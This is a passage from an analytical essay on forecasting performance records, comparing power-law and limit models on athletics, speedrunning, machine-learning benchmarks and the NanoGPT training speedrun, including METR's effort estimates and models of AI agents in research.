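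The changepoint model forecast the next race, in 2024, better than the steady trend did, but its forecast for 2026 was worse. With the published estimates, its median winning time for 2024 is 2:10:52 and the steady trend's is 2:16:51. The actual time was 2:09:56. For 2026, the same fits give 2:07:37 and 2:16:25. Hawi Feysa won in 2:13:33, so the changepoint model was about six minutes too fast and the steady trend about three minutes too slow. One winning time depends on the weather and on who enters, but the changepoint model's improvement of 1.6 minutes a year could not have continued for long.

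### Which forecasts did better

Models that make absurd long-range predictions have often been accurate over a few years, and they have done better than estimates of the limits of human performance. The straight lines that Tatem's team fitted to Olympic 100 m results would eventually have women finishing in zero seconds, but the team's predicted ranges for 2008 contained both winning times, Usain Bolt's 9.69 seconds and Shelly-Ann Fraser's 10.78 seconds.

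Filippo Radicchi's *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* forecasts both ultimate limits and upcoming results. In his model, each Olympic winner closes a random share of the gap to an unknown limit, averaging a few per cent. The estimated limits include 8.28 seconds for the men's 100 m, 1:36:11 for the men's marathon and 9:37 for the men's 1,500 m freestyle, in which the record is still over 14 minutes. He also published forecasts for 18 events at the London Olympics two weeks before the Games began. Usain Bolt's winning time in the 100 m, 9.63 seconds, matched the forecast exactly. In 14 of the 18 events, the result fell within the stated margin of one standard deviation, slightly more than the 12 or so expected if the margins were accurate.

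Forecasters in athletics have rarely compared their forecasts with the no-change baseline. For Radicchi's forecasts, that baseline is the winning result from Beijing four years earlier. His forecast was closer in nine events and the baseline in the other nine. The probabilities he gave for new world records add up to 4.3 across the 18 events, and the winners set two.

The swimming forecast for 2024 was right about 5 of 12 events, while a forecast of no new records would have been right about 9. To avoid distortion from the banned suits, Patoz and colleagues estimated the physiology of an ideal runner from each year's best running times, assumed that swimmers produce the same power over the same duration, and extended the trends to 2024. They expected new records in the men's 400 m and 800 m freestyle and in the women's 50 m, 200 m, 400 m and 800 m. Of these, only the women's 200 m record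 fell in 2024, and swimmers also broke two records the forecast had not included, the men's 100 m and 1,500 m. The forecast's average error was 0.56% of speed, much larger than the 0.04% by which Bobby Finke broke the 1,500 m record. Three of the other five predicted records fell in 2025, so the method was better at identifying vulnerable records than at predicting the year they would fall.

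## The shrinking size of successive records

Unlike most athletics forecasters, Erdil and Sevilla mainly tested their speedrunning forecasts against the no-change baseline. They forecast each record from its index instead of its date. They first plotted the proportional improvement at each index, averaged over 25 speedrunning categories, and the averages lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. This pattern indicates power-law decay, in which the size of each improvement falls as a fixed power of the record index. With an exponent of −1, the tenth improvement is a tenth as large as the first.

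A speedrunning category is a game plus a set of rules for finishing it, such as collecting all 120 stars in *Super Mario 64*. Erdil and Sevilla's 1,731 records came from every category with at least 50 records in the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com in October 2022. Extending the search to the 1,000 most popular games raised the number of categories to 53 and barely changed the results.

### The regression

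For each category *c*, the model is

ln(ln(*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁)) = α_c + β_c · ln *t* + ε

Here *R*ₜ is the time of the *t*th record. The inner logarithm measures the improvement and is almost equal to the percentage cut when the cut is small (going from 100 seconds to 99 gives 0.01005). The number α_c sets the size of the category's first improvement, the exponent β_c sets how quickly later ones shrink, and ε is random noise from a normal distribution. Without the noise, the formula becomes

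ln(*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁) = *A* · *t*^β, where *A* = e^α

A young series has few points, so its exponent is hard to estimate. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records of each category, which contain only nine improvements. Given the noise they found, an exponent estimated from nine improvements has a standard error of about 0.44, while the true exponents seem to differ from game to game by only about 0.33. A forecaster who fitted each game separately would therefore mistake a lot of noise for real differences between games.

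A random-effects model assumes that the games' exponents all come from a common normal distribution. It estimates that distribution from all 225 improvements at once, then places each game's exponent between the game's own best fit and the average, closer to the average when the game's data is noisier. This gives a usable forecast even for a game with three records, because the model also uses data from the 24 other games.

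### Forecasting the next record

Erdil and Sevilla then used the model to predict the remaining 1,481 improvements and compared it with three alternatives: the no-change baseline, a power law fitted to each category separately, and an average of past improvements that gave more weight to recent ones.

| Forecast | Squared-error measure | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.332% | 0.768% |
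| Weighted average of past improvements | 3.319% | 0.678% |
| Power law, each category separately | 3.221% | 0.615% |
| Power law, random effects | 3.203% | 0.591% |

The gain over the baseline is only about 4% on squared errors, but 23% on absolute errors. The few large improvements that account for most of the squared error fell mainly between the 10th and 20th records. When Erdil and Sevilla started the test at the 20th record instead, the baseline's squared-error figure dropped from 3.33% to 1.35%.

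The paper reports that the small gain is highly significant (*p* < 10⁻⁵) because the model beat the baseline in almost every case. It never gives the share of cases, and the caption that should contain it still has the placeholder "X%". Beating this baseline often is also not very hard. If the true improvement is 1%, any forecast between zero and 2% is closer than a forecast of no change. The significance test also resampled the 1,481 forecasts as if they were independent, although they come from only 25 categories, so the true *p*-value is probably larger.

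The comparison put the random-effects model at a disadvantage, because it used no data after the tenth record, while the other two methods could use every record up to the one before the forecast. Pooling the games helped most when there were few records, as expected. With only three records to start from, fitting each game separately barely improved on the baseline (3.538% against 3.546%), while the random-effects model reached 3.285%. With 30 records, the separate fits were slightly ahead.

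### Forecasting eight weeks ahead

In 2021 Sevilla had tried to predict what a speedrunning record would be after a fixed period, such as a month, and had left open the problem of beating the no-change baseline. To solve it, Erdil and Sevilla added a model of the waits between records:

ln(*T*ₜ₊₁ − *T*ₜ) = ζ_c + γ_c · *t* + ε

*T*ₜ is the date of the *t*th record, ζ_c sets the length of the early waits, and γ_c is the rate at which waits grow. If a category's γ_c was positive, they simulated future waits from the formula. If it was negative, the formula implied that records would arrive ever faster without end, so they instead drew waits at random from the category's past. They call this a crude way of building in common sense, and it worked.

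They combined the simulated waits with power-law improvements, this time fitted to each category separately. They made a forecast at every record from the 15th to the 45th, 775 in all. For forecasts eight weeks ahead, the squared-error measure was 3.17% for the model and 3.99% for the baseline, a reduction of about 21%. That is five times the reduction for forecasts of the next record, probably because several records can fall within eight weeks and their random errors partly cancel.

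Each of these forecasts starts on a day when a record was broken. Such days fall disproportionately in periods when records are broken often, which is when the no-change baseline is least accurate. A forecaster who starts on an ordinary day, perhaps a year after the last record, should expect a smaller advantage over that baseline.

### A floor or no floor

Whether the fitted record has a limit depends entirely on whether the exponent is below −1. To see why, treat the improvements as a smooth curve and add them up from the first record to the *T*th:

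ln *R*_T = ln *R*₁ − *A* · (*T*^(β+1) − 1) / (β + 1)

If β is below −1, *T*^(β+1) shrinks toward zero as *T* grows, and the record approaches a positive floor of *R*₁ · exp(*A*/(β + 1)). If β is above −1, *T*^(β+1) grows without limit and the record approaches zero. The record also approaches zero when β is exactly −1, because the sum becomes *A* ln *T*, which grows without limit.

Erdil and Sevilla's two fits to the same games give exponents on opposite sides of −1. Fitting the first ten records gives an average exponent of −1.297 and an α of −2.029, so *A* is 0.131 and the floor is exp(−0.131/0.297), about 64% of the first record. Fitting the first fifty gives an α of −2.484 and an exponent of −0.934, which implies no floor. The table applies the formula to both fits.

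| Record index | Time as a share of the first record, fit to first 10 | Fit to first 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 81% |
| 50 | 74% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 65% | 15% |
| Limit | 64% | 0% |

The two fits match at the tenth record and are only five points apart at the fiftieth, but they differ completely on the limit, as Forecasters A and B did in the invented contest.

The ten-record fit also appeared more accurate than it was. Its 95% interval for the average exponent ran from −1.514 to −1.081, so a forecaster with only those data would have been confident that a typical speedrun has a floor. With *A* held fixed, that interval corresponds to floors between 77% and 20% of the first record. The interval from fifty records, −1.011 to −0.858, does not overlap the ten-record interval.

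Even with the exponent settled, the 64% is a rough estimate. The smooth curve underestimates the large early steps, and adding up the improvements one by one gives a floor of 59%. Noise lowers the floor further, to roughly 46%, because errors that are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale make the average improvement about one and a half times the typical one.

No one can finish a game in zero seconds, so the fifty-record result means only that the floor was not yet visible in the records. This may be partly because Erdil and Sevilla required fifty records per game, which excluded any game whose runners reached its floor after twenty. They concluded that they could not tell whether the typical speedrun has a detectable floor. The exponents vary a little between games, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so by their fit roughly a quarter of the categories have an exponent below −1.

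Erdil and Sevilla also show that repeated random draws would produce an exponent of −1 if the logarithms of the times followed a Gumbel distribution, although they reject models of repeated draws as explanations. An earlier model of athletics records by Sevilla and Jonathan Lindbloom assumed that the times themselves followed a Gumbel distribution, and Erdil and Sevilla suggest that its results may need revising.

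### The same model on machine-learning benchmarks

For machine learning they used Papers with Code, a website that listed the best published results on each benchmark. They collected 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021, keeping only scores bounded between 0% and 100% and converting them all to error rates. A percentage cut in time makes no sense on a scale with two ends, so they measured each improvement in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the error rate:

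ln(log-odds of *R*ₜ − log-odds of *R*ₜ₊₁) = α_c + β · ln *t* + ε

On this scale, raising accuracy from 97% to 99% adds 1.12 units, and raising it from 50% to 52% adds 0.08. An exponent below −1 would again mean a positive floor, this time on the error rate.

Erdil and Sevilla could use the 254 benchmarks that had at least three improvements, and they held back the last improvement on each as the test. The model's squared-error measure was 16.9%, against 24.0% for the no-change baseline, and its absolute error was 10.6%, against 16.9%. The gain is much larger than in speedrunning, largely because the improvements themselves were larger. Their average size, which equals the baseline's absolute error, was 16.9% on these short series and 0.77% on speedruns past their tenth record. Erdil and Sevilla had too little data to build a moving-average forecast, so they compared the model only with the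 no-change baseline, the weakest comparison. They also did not try to forecast when improvements would come.

The average exponent was −0.573, with a 95% interval from −0.686 to −0.460. Because this is well above −1, they concluded that benchmarks were "far from saturation". They expected the pattern to change as scores approached the error that no system can remove, but saw no sign of this in their data.

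"Far" here is measured in records, and can mean dozens of them. With their average coefficients, a benchmark that starts at 50% error needs roughly 65 improvements to reach 1%, while the longest series in their data contained 13.

Such short series also leave the shape of the decay uncertain. Erdil and Sevilla tried exponential decay, in which each improvement is on average a fixed fraction of the one before, and its squared-error measure was 17.3%, almost as good as the power law's 16.9%. They did not think the data could settle which model was right, and Epoch AI wrote the same in its summary. But exponential decay, like Forecaster A's rule, always leads to a floor, so the data could not distinguish a model in which every benchmark has a floor from one in which none does. The evidence for the conclusion is that improvements were shrinking slowly, which holds under either model.

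They also worried that the power law might not hold outside games. A popular game may at first attract far more effort than its difficulty requires, a situation they call a resource overhang. Improvements might then follow a power law until the overhang runs out and decay exponentially afterwards. A standard equation from growth economics can produce this pattern, but it fitted the speedrunning data poorly, which made them doubt the explanation.

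### One surprise in fifty

The noise in the model is large in both settings, with a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale. If the model's typical forecast for the next improvement is 1%, the 95% range runs from about 0.14% to 7.4%. When Erdil and Sevilla checked this against the machine-learning results, about 2% of the forecasts were off by a factor of 7.4 or more, close to what the model implies.

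Only one improvement in fifty is seven times larger than expected, but a series of 13 improvements has about a 23% chance of containing at least one, if the errors are independent. Someone tracking ten such benchmarks should expect to see two or three. These jumps matter most for forecasting when a benchmark will saturate, because a single one can take it most of the way to its ceiling.

The model also does not account for lasting changes of pace. Progress in some speedrunning categories went from slow to much faster, presumably when runners found a new technique, and the regression treats the change as a series of random errors in the same direction. Erdil and Sevilla tried hidden Markov models, which assume that a series switches between unseen states such as slow and fast progress. These did no better than the simple regression. Only a few of the 25 categories showed a break and none appeared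 to have two, so there was little data on such changes.

### What happened to the benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla plotted six well-known benchmarks from their set, including mini-ImageNet, which tests whether a system can recognise new kinds of object after seeing one picture of each. The best error rate on mini-ImageNet was still above 10% in late 2021. *Verbalized Representation Learning for Interpretable Few-Shot Generalization* (2024) lists a system with 98.24% accuracy, so researchers had removed more than four fifths of the remaining error in three years. Mini-ImageNet had plenty of room for improvement in 2021, as the model implied, and now has almost none. Much of the progress probably came from a regime break, since the newer systems start from large general models whose training pictures are likely to include the same kinds of object.

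Another of the six tests whether systems can find objects in the COCO collection of photographs. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a general-purpose image model, reported a new best COCO detection score of 66.1 out of 100 and called performance on such benchmarks "mostly saturated". Researchers thus regard COCO as nearly finished, although the best score is still a third short of the nominal maximum. Either the practical ceiling is far below 100 or, in Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the benchmark has stagnated.

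ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark on Papers with Code, slowed down soonest. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of the mistakes that top models still made on it, reported that the largest models exceeded 90% accuracy in May 2022. In 2026, the best score on Codesota's *ImageNet-1K* leaderboard, which labels the benchmark saturated, was 91.0%. Problems with the labels may explain the stall. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) cites earlier work that found label errors in about 20% of the test images, and 15–21% of the images contain objects from more than one class. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a perfect system would score only about 80%, so the leading models must be reproducing many of the errors, and further gains may only mean reproducing more of them.

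Human-level scores are common too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists ImageNet and SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tests, among the benchmarks on which the best systems match or beat people. Akhtar and colleagues found that 54.5% of the text benchmarks they studied that were more than five years old were saturated by their measure, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. The difference is not statistically significant.

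The 2023 conclusion therefore holds for some of these benchmarks and was already doubtful for others when it appeared. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) had used the same website in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* and concluded almost the opposite, that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly approached saturation. They sorted 1,079 series of best scores by shape. In 460 the scores rose steadily, in 378 they rose early and then stopped, and in 241 they stayed flat and then jumped. The 378 that stopped rising include benchmarks that researchers had abandoned or could not yet improve as well as ones that had reached a ceiling, so that group overstates saturation. Shape was also a poor guide to the future, since their example of steady growth was ImageNet, where progress has since slowed.

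Two features of Erdil and Sevilla's method explain most of the disagreement. First, they gave all the benchmarks the same exponent, because letting it vary did not improve the forecasts, so the fit could not identify the few that were nearly exhausted. Second, and more importantly, they indexed the model by record number, which leaves out the time since the last record. If no one improves a benchmark for four years, those years add no data, so a benchmark stuck at its floor contributes only its earlier improvements. Ott and colleagues plotted scores against date, which makes a long flat stretch easy to see.

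The direct check would be to extend all 435 series to the present and refit the model, but their source, Papers with Code, is no longer available. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), Meta shut the site down in July 2025 and its leaderboards disappeared. Codesota presents itself as the successor, but it often dates results by when it found them. For example, its ImageNet page lists ResNet-50, a model from 2015, under December 2025. Rebuilding the series would therefore mean taking the dates from the original papers.

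## The NanoGPT speedrun as a test

The Papers with Code series are hard to rebuild, but the NanoGPT speedrun has a public table with the time, date, code and contributors of every record. A forecaster can apply the record models to what contestants had achieved by a past date and compare the forecasts with what happened next. Mid-2025 is a good date to choose because the record had barely moved for months and seemed to have reached a floor.

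### The contest

In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published code that matched the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, after 45 minutes of training on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) made that time the first record and set the rules. Contestants also use eight H100s, and they train a model until its loss is 3.28 or lower on a fixed sample of text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. At a loss of 3.28, the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%.

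Contestants may change almost everything else, including the model's design, but not the stream of tokens it learns from. In January 2025 one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the record was 2.99, by dividing the text into tokens more efficiently. Jordan listed the run as notable but did not count it as a record. The official record did not get below 2.77 minutes until its 29th entry.

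The loss also varies from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their average loss meets the target.

A record from spring 2026 is typical of how contestants gain time. Three Yale students set it, and one of them describes the work in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). They started from code that trained for 1,440 steps. Cutting 30 steps saved 1.6 seconds but raised the average loss to 3.283, just over the limit. They then added a small correction to the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. This took about a second more but lowered the loss enough to allow the shorter schedule. Together, the two changes saved about 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%.

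### The record series

Jordan's table gives dates for the first 21 records, and Brunborg's list continues the times to October 2026.

| Record | Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's code |
| 3 | 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new method of updating the model's weights |
| 12 | 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | a new software library for attention |
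| 21 | 26 January 2025 | 2.93 min | smaller batches of text |
| 62 | 20 January 2026 | 99.3 s | a lookup table for pairs of tokens |
| 78 | March 2026 | 85.56 s | a tighter software setting |
| 93 | 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | hints from a much larger lookup table |

Contestants made training about 15 times faster in eight months, and then progress almost stopped. Three small improvements took the record from a re-timed 180.8 seconds to 178.0. In May 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* still counted 21 records. The next large group of records began in July.

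### Three forecasts from mid-2025

The forecasts below are reconstructions made after the fact. They use only the records set before 1 July 2025 and two exponents that Erdil and Sevilla published in 2023.

The first forecast fits a limiting exponential through three equally spaced readings. Rounded to whole minutes, the readings are 45, 3 and 3, and the formula gives

(45 × 3 − 3²) / (45 + 3 − 2 × 3) = 126 / 42 = 3 minutes

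The actual record times on 28 May 2024, 13 December 2024 and 1 July 2025 were 2,700, 228 and 178 seconds, which put the floor at 177 seconds. Record 25, which used a version of PyTorch (the software that runs the training) from 13 July 2025, took 173.8 seconds, below that floor. Whenever the last two times are equal, the formula returns that time as the floor regardless of the first, so it cannot distinguish a pause in progress from a limit.

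The second forecast uses power-law decay with Erdil and Sevilla's two average exponents for video games, −0.934 and −1.297. For each exponent, choosing the size of the first improvement makes the smooth curve fall from 45 minutes at record 1 to 3 minutes at record 21, and the curve then gives a time for record 78. A third version estimates the exponent from the contest's own first 20 improvements as −0.70, with a standard error of 0.17.

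The third forecast is the no-change baseline.

| Forecast from 1 July 2025 | Time at record 78 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting exponential | at least 177 s | at least 107% too slow |
| No change | 178 s | 108% too slow |
| Power law, exponent −0.934 | 47 s | 45% too fast |
| Power law, exponent −1.297 | 99 s | 16% too slow |
| Power law, the contest's own exponent | 21 s | 75% too fast |
| Actual time | 85.56 s | |

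Adding up the improvements one by one, instead of using the smooth curve, changes the three power-law forecasts to 56, 113 and 25 seconds. The actual time still lies between the first two. Using the contest's own data made the forecast worse, because the large early gains led the model to predict more large gains.

The most accurate forecast was right partly by accident, because it overestimated the early improvements and underestimated the later ones, and the two errors nearly cancelled. With an exponent of −1.297, the improvements should have shrunk from about 2.6% just after record 21 to 0.5% just before record 78. Instead they stayed roughly level, with records 22 to 40 cutting the time by an average of 1.3% each, records 41 to 59 by 1.5%, and records 60 to 78 by 1.2%.

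Which exponent looks better also depends on when we compare them. For record 92, the forecast was 39 seconds with an exponent of −0.934 and 94 seconds with −1.297. The actual time was 39.9 seconds. One record later, the −0.934 forecast was still 39 seconds, but the actual time was 6.7. The −1.297 curve also implied that times would never fall below about 29 seconds, and contestants have now beaten that limit.

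Even a model that allowed for large random variation would have given the last step almost no chance. With the −0.934 exponent, the expected improvement at that point was 1.2% on the logarithmic scale, and Brunborg's was about 150 times that. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1 on Erdil and Sevilla's scale, as in their video-game data, a deviation that large would occur about once in four million records.

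### How fast the records came

The power-law forecasts take the number of records as given, so a forecaster in July 2025 would also have had to predict when record 78 would arrive.

In the first 13 months, contestants set 24 records, or one every 17 days on average. At that pace, the next 54 would have taken until January 2028, but they took only until March 2026, or about one every five days.

The pace varied widely around this average. The longest of the first 20 waits was 120 days, in the summer of 2024, but half of them lasted six days or less. Then, in early 2025, more than three months passed without a record. This pattern looks like a series of bursts, and fits neither a constant rate nor steadily growing waits.

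Forecasting the record time on a given date requires both the waiting-time estimate and the power law. At one record every 17 days, contestants would have reached about record 39 by mid-March 2026. For that record, the power law gives 97 seconds with the −0.934 exponent and 132 seconds with −1.297. The actual time in mid-March was about 86 seconds. By date, the −0.934 forecast was the better one, at 13% too slow, because it overestimated the size of the improvements while the waiting-time estimate greatly underestimated their number, and these errors partly offset each other. Both forecasts beat the no-change baseline, which was again about twice the actual time.

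In a contest this small, a few people can strongly affect how fast records fall. METR interviewed two contributors in 2026 who had set 25 of the first 82 records between them. One was active mainly from September or October until December, trying something most days. Each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A forecaster could not have learned from the record table in July 2025 that these people would devote much of their spare time to the contest.

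### Why there was no floor at three minutes

The slowdown in early 2025 came when contestants had used up most of the techniques that other researchers had already published. In April 2026 METR, with help from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, sorted the first 77 records by where the idea behind each one came from. Imported ideas were existing techniques that contestants applied directly, adapted ideas needed significant changes, and invented ideas came from the contest itself.

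| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | the Flash Attention 3 library (record 29) | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | shortcut connections borrowed from image models (record 11) | 3.0 times |
| Invented | Paired Head Attention (record 58) | 1.6 times |

The three speedups multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31x. Contestants imported or adapted the techniques behind almost all of the first 20 records, and Muon was the only invention in that group. A third of the later records came from inventions.

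Karpathy's starting code was fast for its size but left out many published methods. Contestants could look these up, try them and often gain 10% or more at once. Record 12 cut the time by 30%, mainly by switching to an attention library that PyTorch's developers had just released. Once contestants had adopted most of the useful methods, they had to find improvements themselves, and these were much smaller. METR found that, up to April 2026, no record after the 19th cut the time by more than 8%.

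Fitting one curve across both periods makes the slowdown after the easy gains look like the approach to a limit. As in the women's marathon, the early data measured how fast people caught up with what was already possible. A forecaster in mid-2025 could have suspected this from the table, because its descriptions of the early records name well-known published methods.

METR also graded how original each idea was, from shallow changes, such as adjusting a setting, to breakthroughs that others adopted widely. Deep ideas appeared throughout the contest, and shallow and moderate ones accounted for about 21 of the 31-fold speedup, so the slowdown did not come from a lack of original ideas later in the contest. The grades are one researcher's judgement, made with an AI assistant, and many records combine several changes. But the difference in origin between early and late records is large enough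 that it would remain even if a fair number of cases were classified differently.

The limit on the size of later gains was also temporary. Record 90 cut the time by 8.1%, record 92 by 41% and record 93 by 83%. The last two relied heavily on lookup tables of token sequences, which contestants had already tried on a small scale. A table for pairs of tokens produced record 62 (ClassicLarry, 2026, *New Record*), which cut the time by 5.3%, the largest improvement between records 20 and 89. Record 92 used a table with 84.6 million rows, and Brunborg built one from 37 billion tokens of text.

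Brunborg's method works because language models learn little from text they see only once or twice, while a lookup table can store it exactly. The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On these passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record model. However, most of the total gain comes from ordinary short phrases.

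A forecaster who replaced the 2025 curve with a constant improvement of 1.3% per record would have done well for a while. Starting from record 78, this rule gives 72 seconds for record 91, which took 67.6. It gives 71 and 70 seconds for the next two records, which took 39.9 and 6.7. Earlier in 2026, Gundlach had allowed for such a fall in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. He expected the contest to reach a limit eventually, but thought training could first become several orders of magnitude more efficient, especially if contestants made larger changes to the model's design.

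### The cost of a 1% gain

The work each improvement takes is a better indicator of a nearby limit than the improvement's size. Contestants choose when to submit and how many changes to combine, so they partly control how much each record improves on the last. But if they were close to the limit, each further 1% should take more and more work.

In July 2026, METR estimated how much time human contestants spend per improvement. The two people it interviewed recalled spending 5 to 40 hours on each of six records, or 142 hours in total for a combined gain of 9.8%. That is about 14 hours per 1%. Most of the time went on ideas that failed. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 hours looking for a promising idea and then three to five hours tuning it.

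METR then had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the work behind every record from the code changes and related discussion. METR warned the model that a finished solution looks easier to reach than it was. The model estimated an average of 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1%. For the six records with human estimates, its total was 37% lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. The adjusted figure was about 16 hours per 1% since record 19. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

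The contest up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours by this estimate. The first 19 records took roughly 330 of those hours and cut the training time from 45 minutes to just over three. The remaining 1,300 or so hours cut it by a further 57%. Each 1% reduction took about 12 times as many hours after around record 19, when few published methods were left. METR found a similar difference between types of idea, with about 2 hours per 1% for imported ideas and roughly eight times as many for invented ones.

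After that jump the cost stayed flat while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR expresses this with an equation that Jones proposed in 1995 for economic growth:

growth rate of *A* = *R* · *A*^(−φ)

Here *A* is the training speed, *R* is the research effort, and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as speed rises. The speed doubled over this period, but the research effort needed for a 1% gain did not change, so 2^φ is about 1 and φ is about zero. METR found this surprising and doubted that it would hold over a wider range.

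If the hours of work needed for a 1% gain have stayed constant, the current record can't be just above a floor, but there could still be a floor further down. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour of work closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to a floor. With a floor of 60 seconds, the hours needed for a 1% gain would double as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes. With a floor of 30 seconds, they would rise by only 25%, which could easily go undetected in estimates as rough as METR's.

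The last two records are far outside this pattern. At 16 hours per 1%, going from 67.6 seconds to 6.7 would have taken about 3,700 hours, more than twice METR's estimate for the entire contest up to April. Nobody has published how many hours went into them, but unless the total was enormous, the hours needed per 1% must have fallen sharply. That rate had been stable over 60 records, but this did not mean it would stay the same for the next ones.

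### Weak points in the evidence

The most serious weakness of the effort estimate is that the table contains only successes. METR's AI judge read the code of winning entries, and the two interviewees were among the most successful contestants. METR is somewhat reassured that 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the speedup, which suggests that it has not missed a large group. But all 38 set records, so someone who tried for a month and failed is not counted.

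If contestants were running out of ideas, the number of failures would rise first, and the hours behind each success might hardly change. The Yale students tried about two dozen versions of the code, most of which made training slower or the loss worse. In their experience, replacing existing code rarely worked, because other contestants had tuned it for months, but adding something new had a better chance. Both interviewees also told METR that good ideas were becoming harder to find, and that their improving tools and intuition had roughly made up for it. The hours per success could therefore stay flat even as progress gets harder, because contestants are also getting better at finding improvements.

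The AI judge's estimates are weak evidence of a trend. They poorly matched the contributors' own figures on the six records that have both. For record 46, the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the judge estimated about 7 from the short code change. METR calls the conclusion that effort per record stayed the same "very weak". The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which puts the effort at about 11 to 26 hours per 1%. The flat trend depends less on that factor, but it depends on the judge being equally wrong about early and late records.

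Some of the improvements come from software changes, not new ideas from contestants. A PyTorch upgrade cut the time by 2.4% in July 2025, and another cut it by 1.1% in early 2026. Rule changes can also increase the time, as when Jordan banned a compiler setting that had saved about 3 seconds. Over the whole contest, the effect of software changes seems small. Gundlach estimated that almost all of the gain up to early 2026 came from doing fewer arithmetic operations, and that faster execution contributed a factor of only about 1.1. He used AI tools to estimate the number of operations, so the split is approximate. He also warned that loading data and preparing the chips would take up a growing share of the time as runs got shorter, making time a poorer measure of progress in training methods.

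Timing noise matters more for individual records than for the series. The same code runs at different speeds on different machines. The Yale students' starting code had an official time of about 81.8 seconds, but it took them 80.4 seconds on newer H200 chips and 85.9 on rented H100s. Their improvement was only 0.6 seconds. Contestants deal with this by running the old and new code on the same machine and subtracting the difference from the official record. In METR's example, the official record was 86.10 seconds, the contestant could only reproduce 86.74, and the new code took 86.22, so the record fell by 0.52 seconds. An official time therefore comes from a long chain of subtractions, and if contestants submit lucky measurements more often than unlucky ones, the errors add up in one direction. The 0.64-second gap between the official and reproduced times in METR's example suggests that the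 accumulated error was less than 1% by March 2026.

The contest's model is also a tiny fraction of the size of leading systems, with about 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). Jordan acknowledges that some of the methods, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, are unlikely to work on larger models, but others have carried over. In October 2024 he scaled up the contest's code to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of sentence completion for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since adopted Muon.

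## When AI agents make the attempts

Four NanoGPT records from late 2025 and early 2026 list an AI agent as a contributor alongside a person. According to METR, all four agents were specialised research systems rather than general coding assistants. *Aster* (2026) describes one of these agents and reports that it cut the record time by 1.6% (from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, after eight iterations), compared with 1.3% and 0.9% for two others, Hiverge and Locus. The agents' gains were of normal size, since records at that stage cut the time by about 1.2% on average. They came mostly from running much the same calculations more efficiently, which METR considers relatively shallow.

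An agent can try hundreds of changes in a week, so the number of attempts no longer depends on a few contestants' spare time. If those attempts were independent draws, agents would have the same effect as a growing population of athletes, and records would keep falling at a steady rate as long as the number of attempts kept multiplying. But if every agent works from the same small stock of ideas, later attempts will mostly repeat earlier ones.

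### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe the second case. In their model, the possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but slowly. An agent picks faster but can reach only a share λ, the low ones. The share of apples still on the tree is

λ · exp(−*hH* − *aA*) + (1 − λ) · exp(−*hH*)

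where *H* and *A* are the sums spent on people and agents, and *h* and *a* are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. Spending more on agents shrinks only the first term.

As an invented example, suppose that agents can reach 30% of the improvements. For each $1,000 spent, people find 1% of the remaining improvements, and agents find those within their reach at ten times that rate.

| Spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
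|---|---|---|
| $13,500 | 22% | 13% |
| $34,000 | 29% | 29% |
| $69,000 | 30% | 50% |

Doubling the agents' budget from $34,000 adds one point, while doubling the humans' budget adds 21. This is why, in Cunningham and Shetty's model, one agent can be as good as one human even though two agents are not as good as two humans.

The $34,000 at which the two columns meet is what METR calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. A developer who can use both should switch to people sooner, when an extra dollar buys as much from either. In the model this happens at

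ln(λ(*a* − *h*) / ((1 − λ)*h*)) / *a*

which is $13,500 here. People would have needed about $25,000 to find the same 22%, so the agent saves about $11,600.

Under the model, a record series jumps when a stronger generation of agents arrives, then returns to the human pace. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to be smoother, because developers release models quickly, human discoveries open up new work for agents, and people also use AI as an assistant. Their calibration is loose, since they equate the ability of agents in March 2026 with about a week of professional work on a frontier algorithm in one passage and about a month in another.

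### Reproducing what people had found

The first experiments tested whether agents could find improvements that people had already made. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, the score on each of the 19 tasks is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

(previous record − agent's time) / (previous record − next record)

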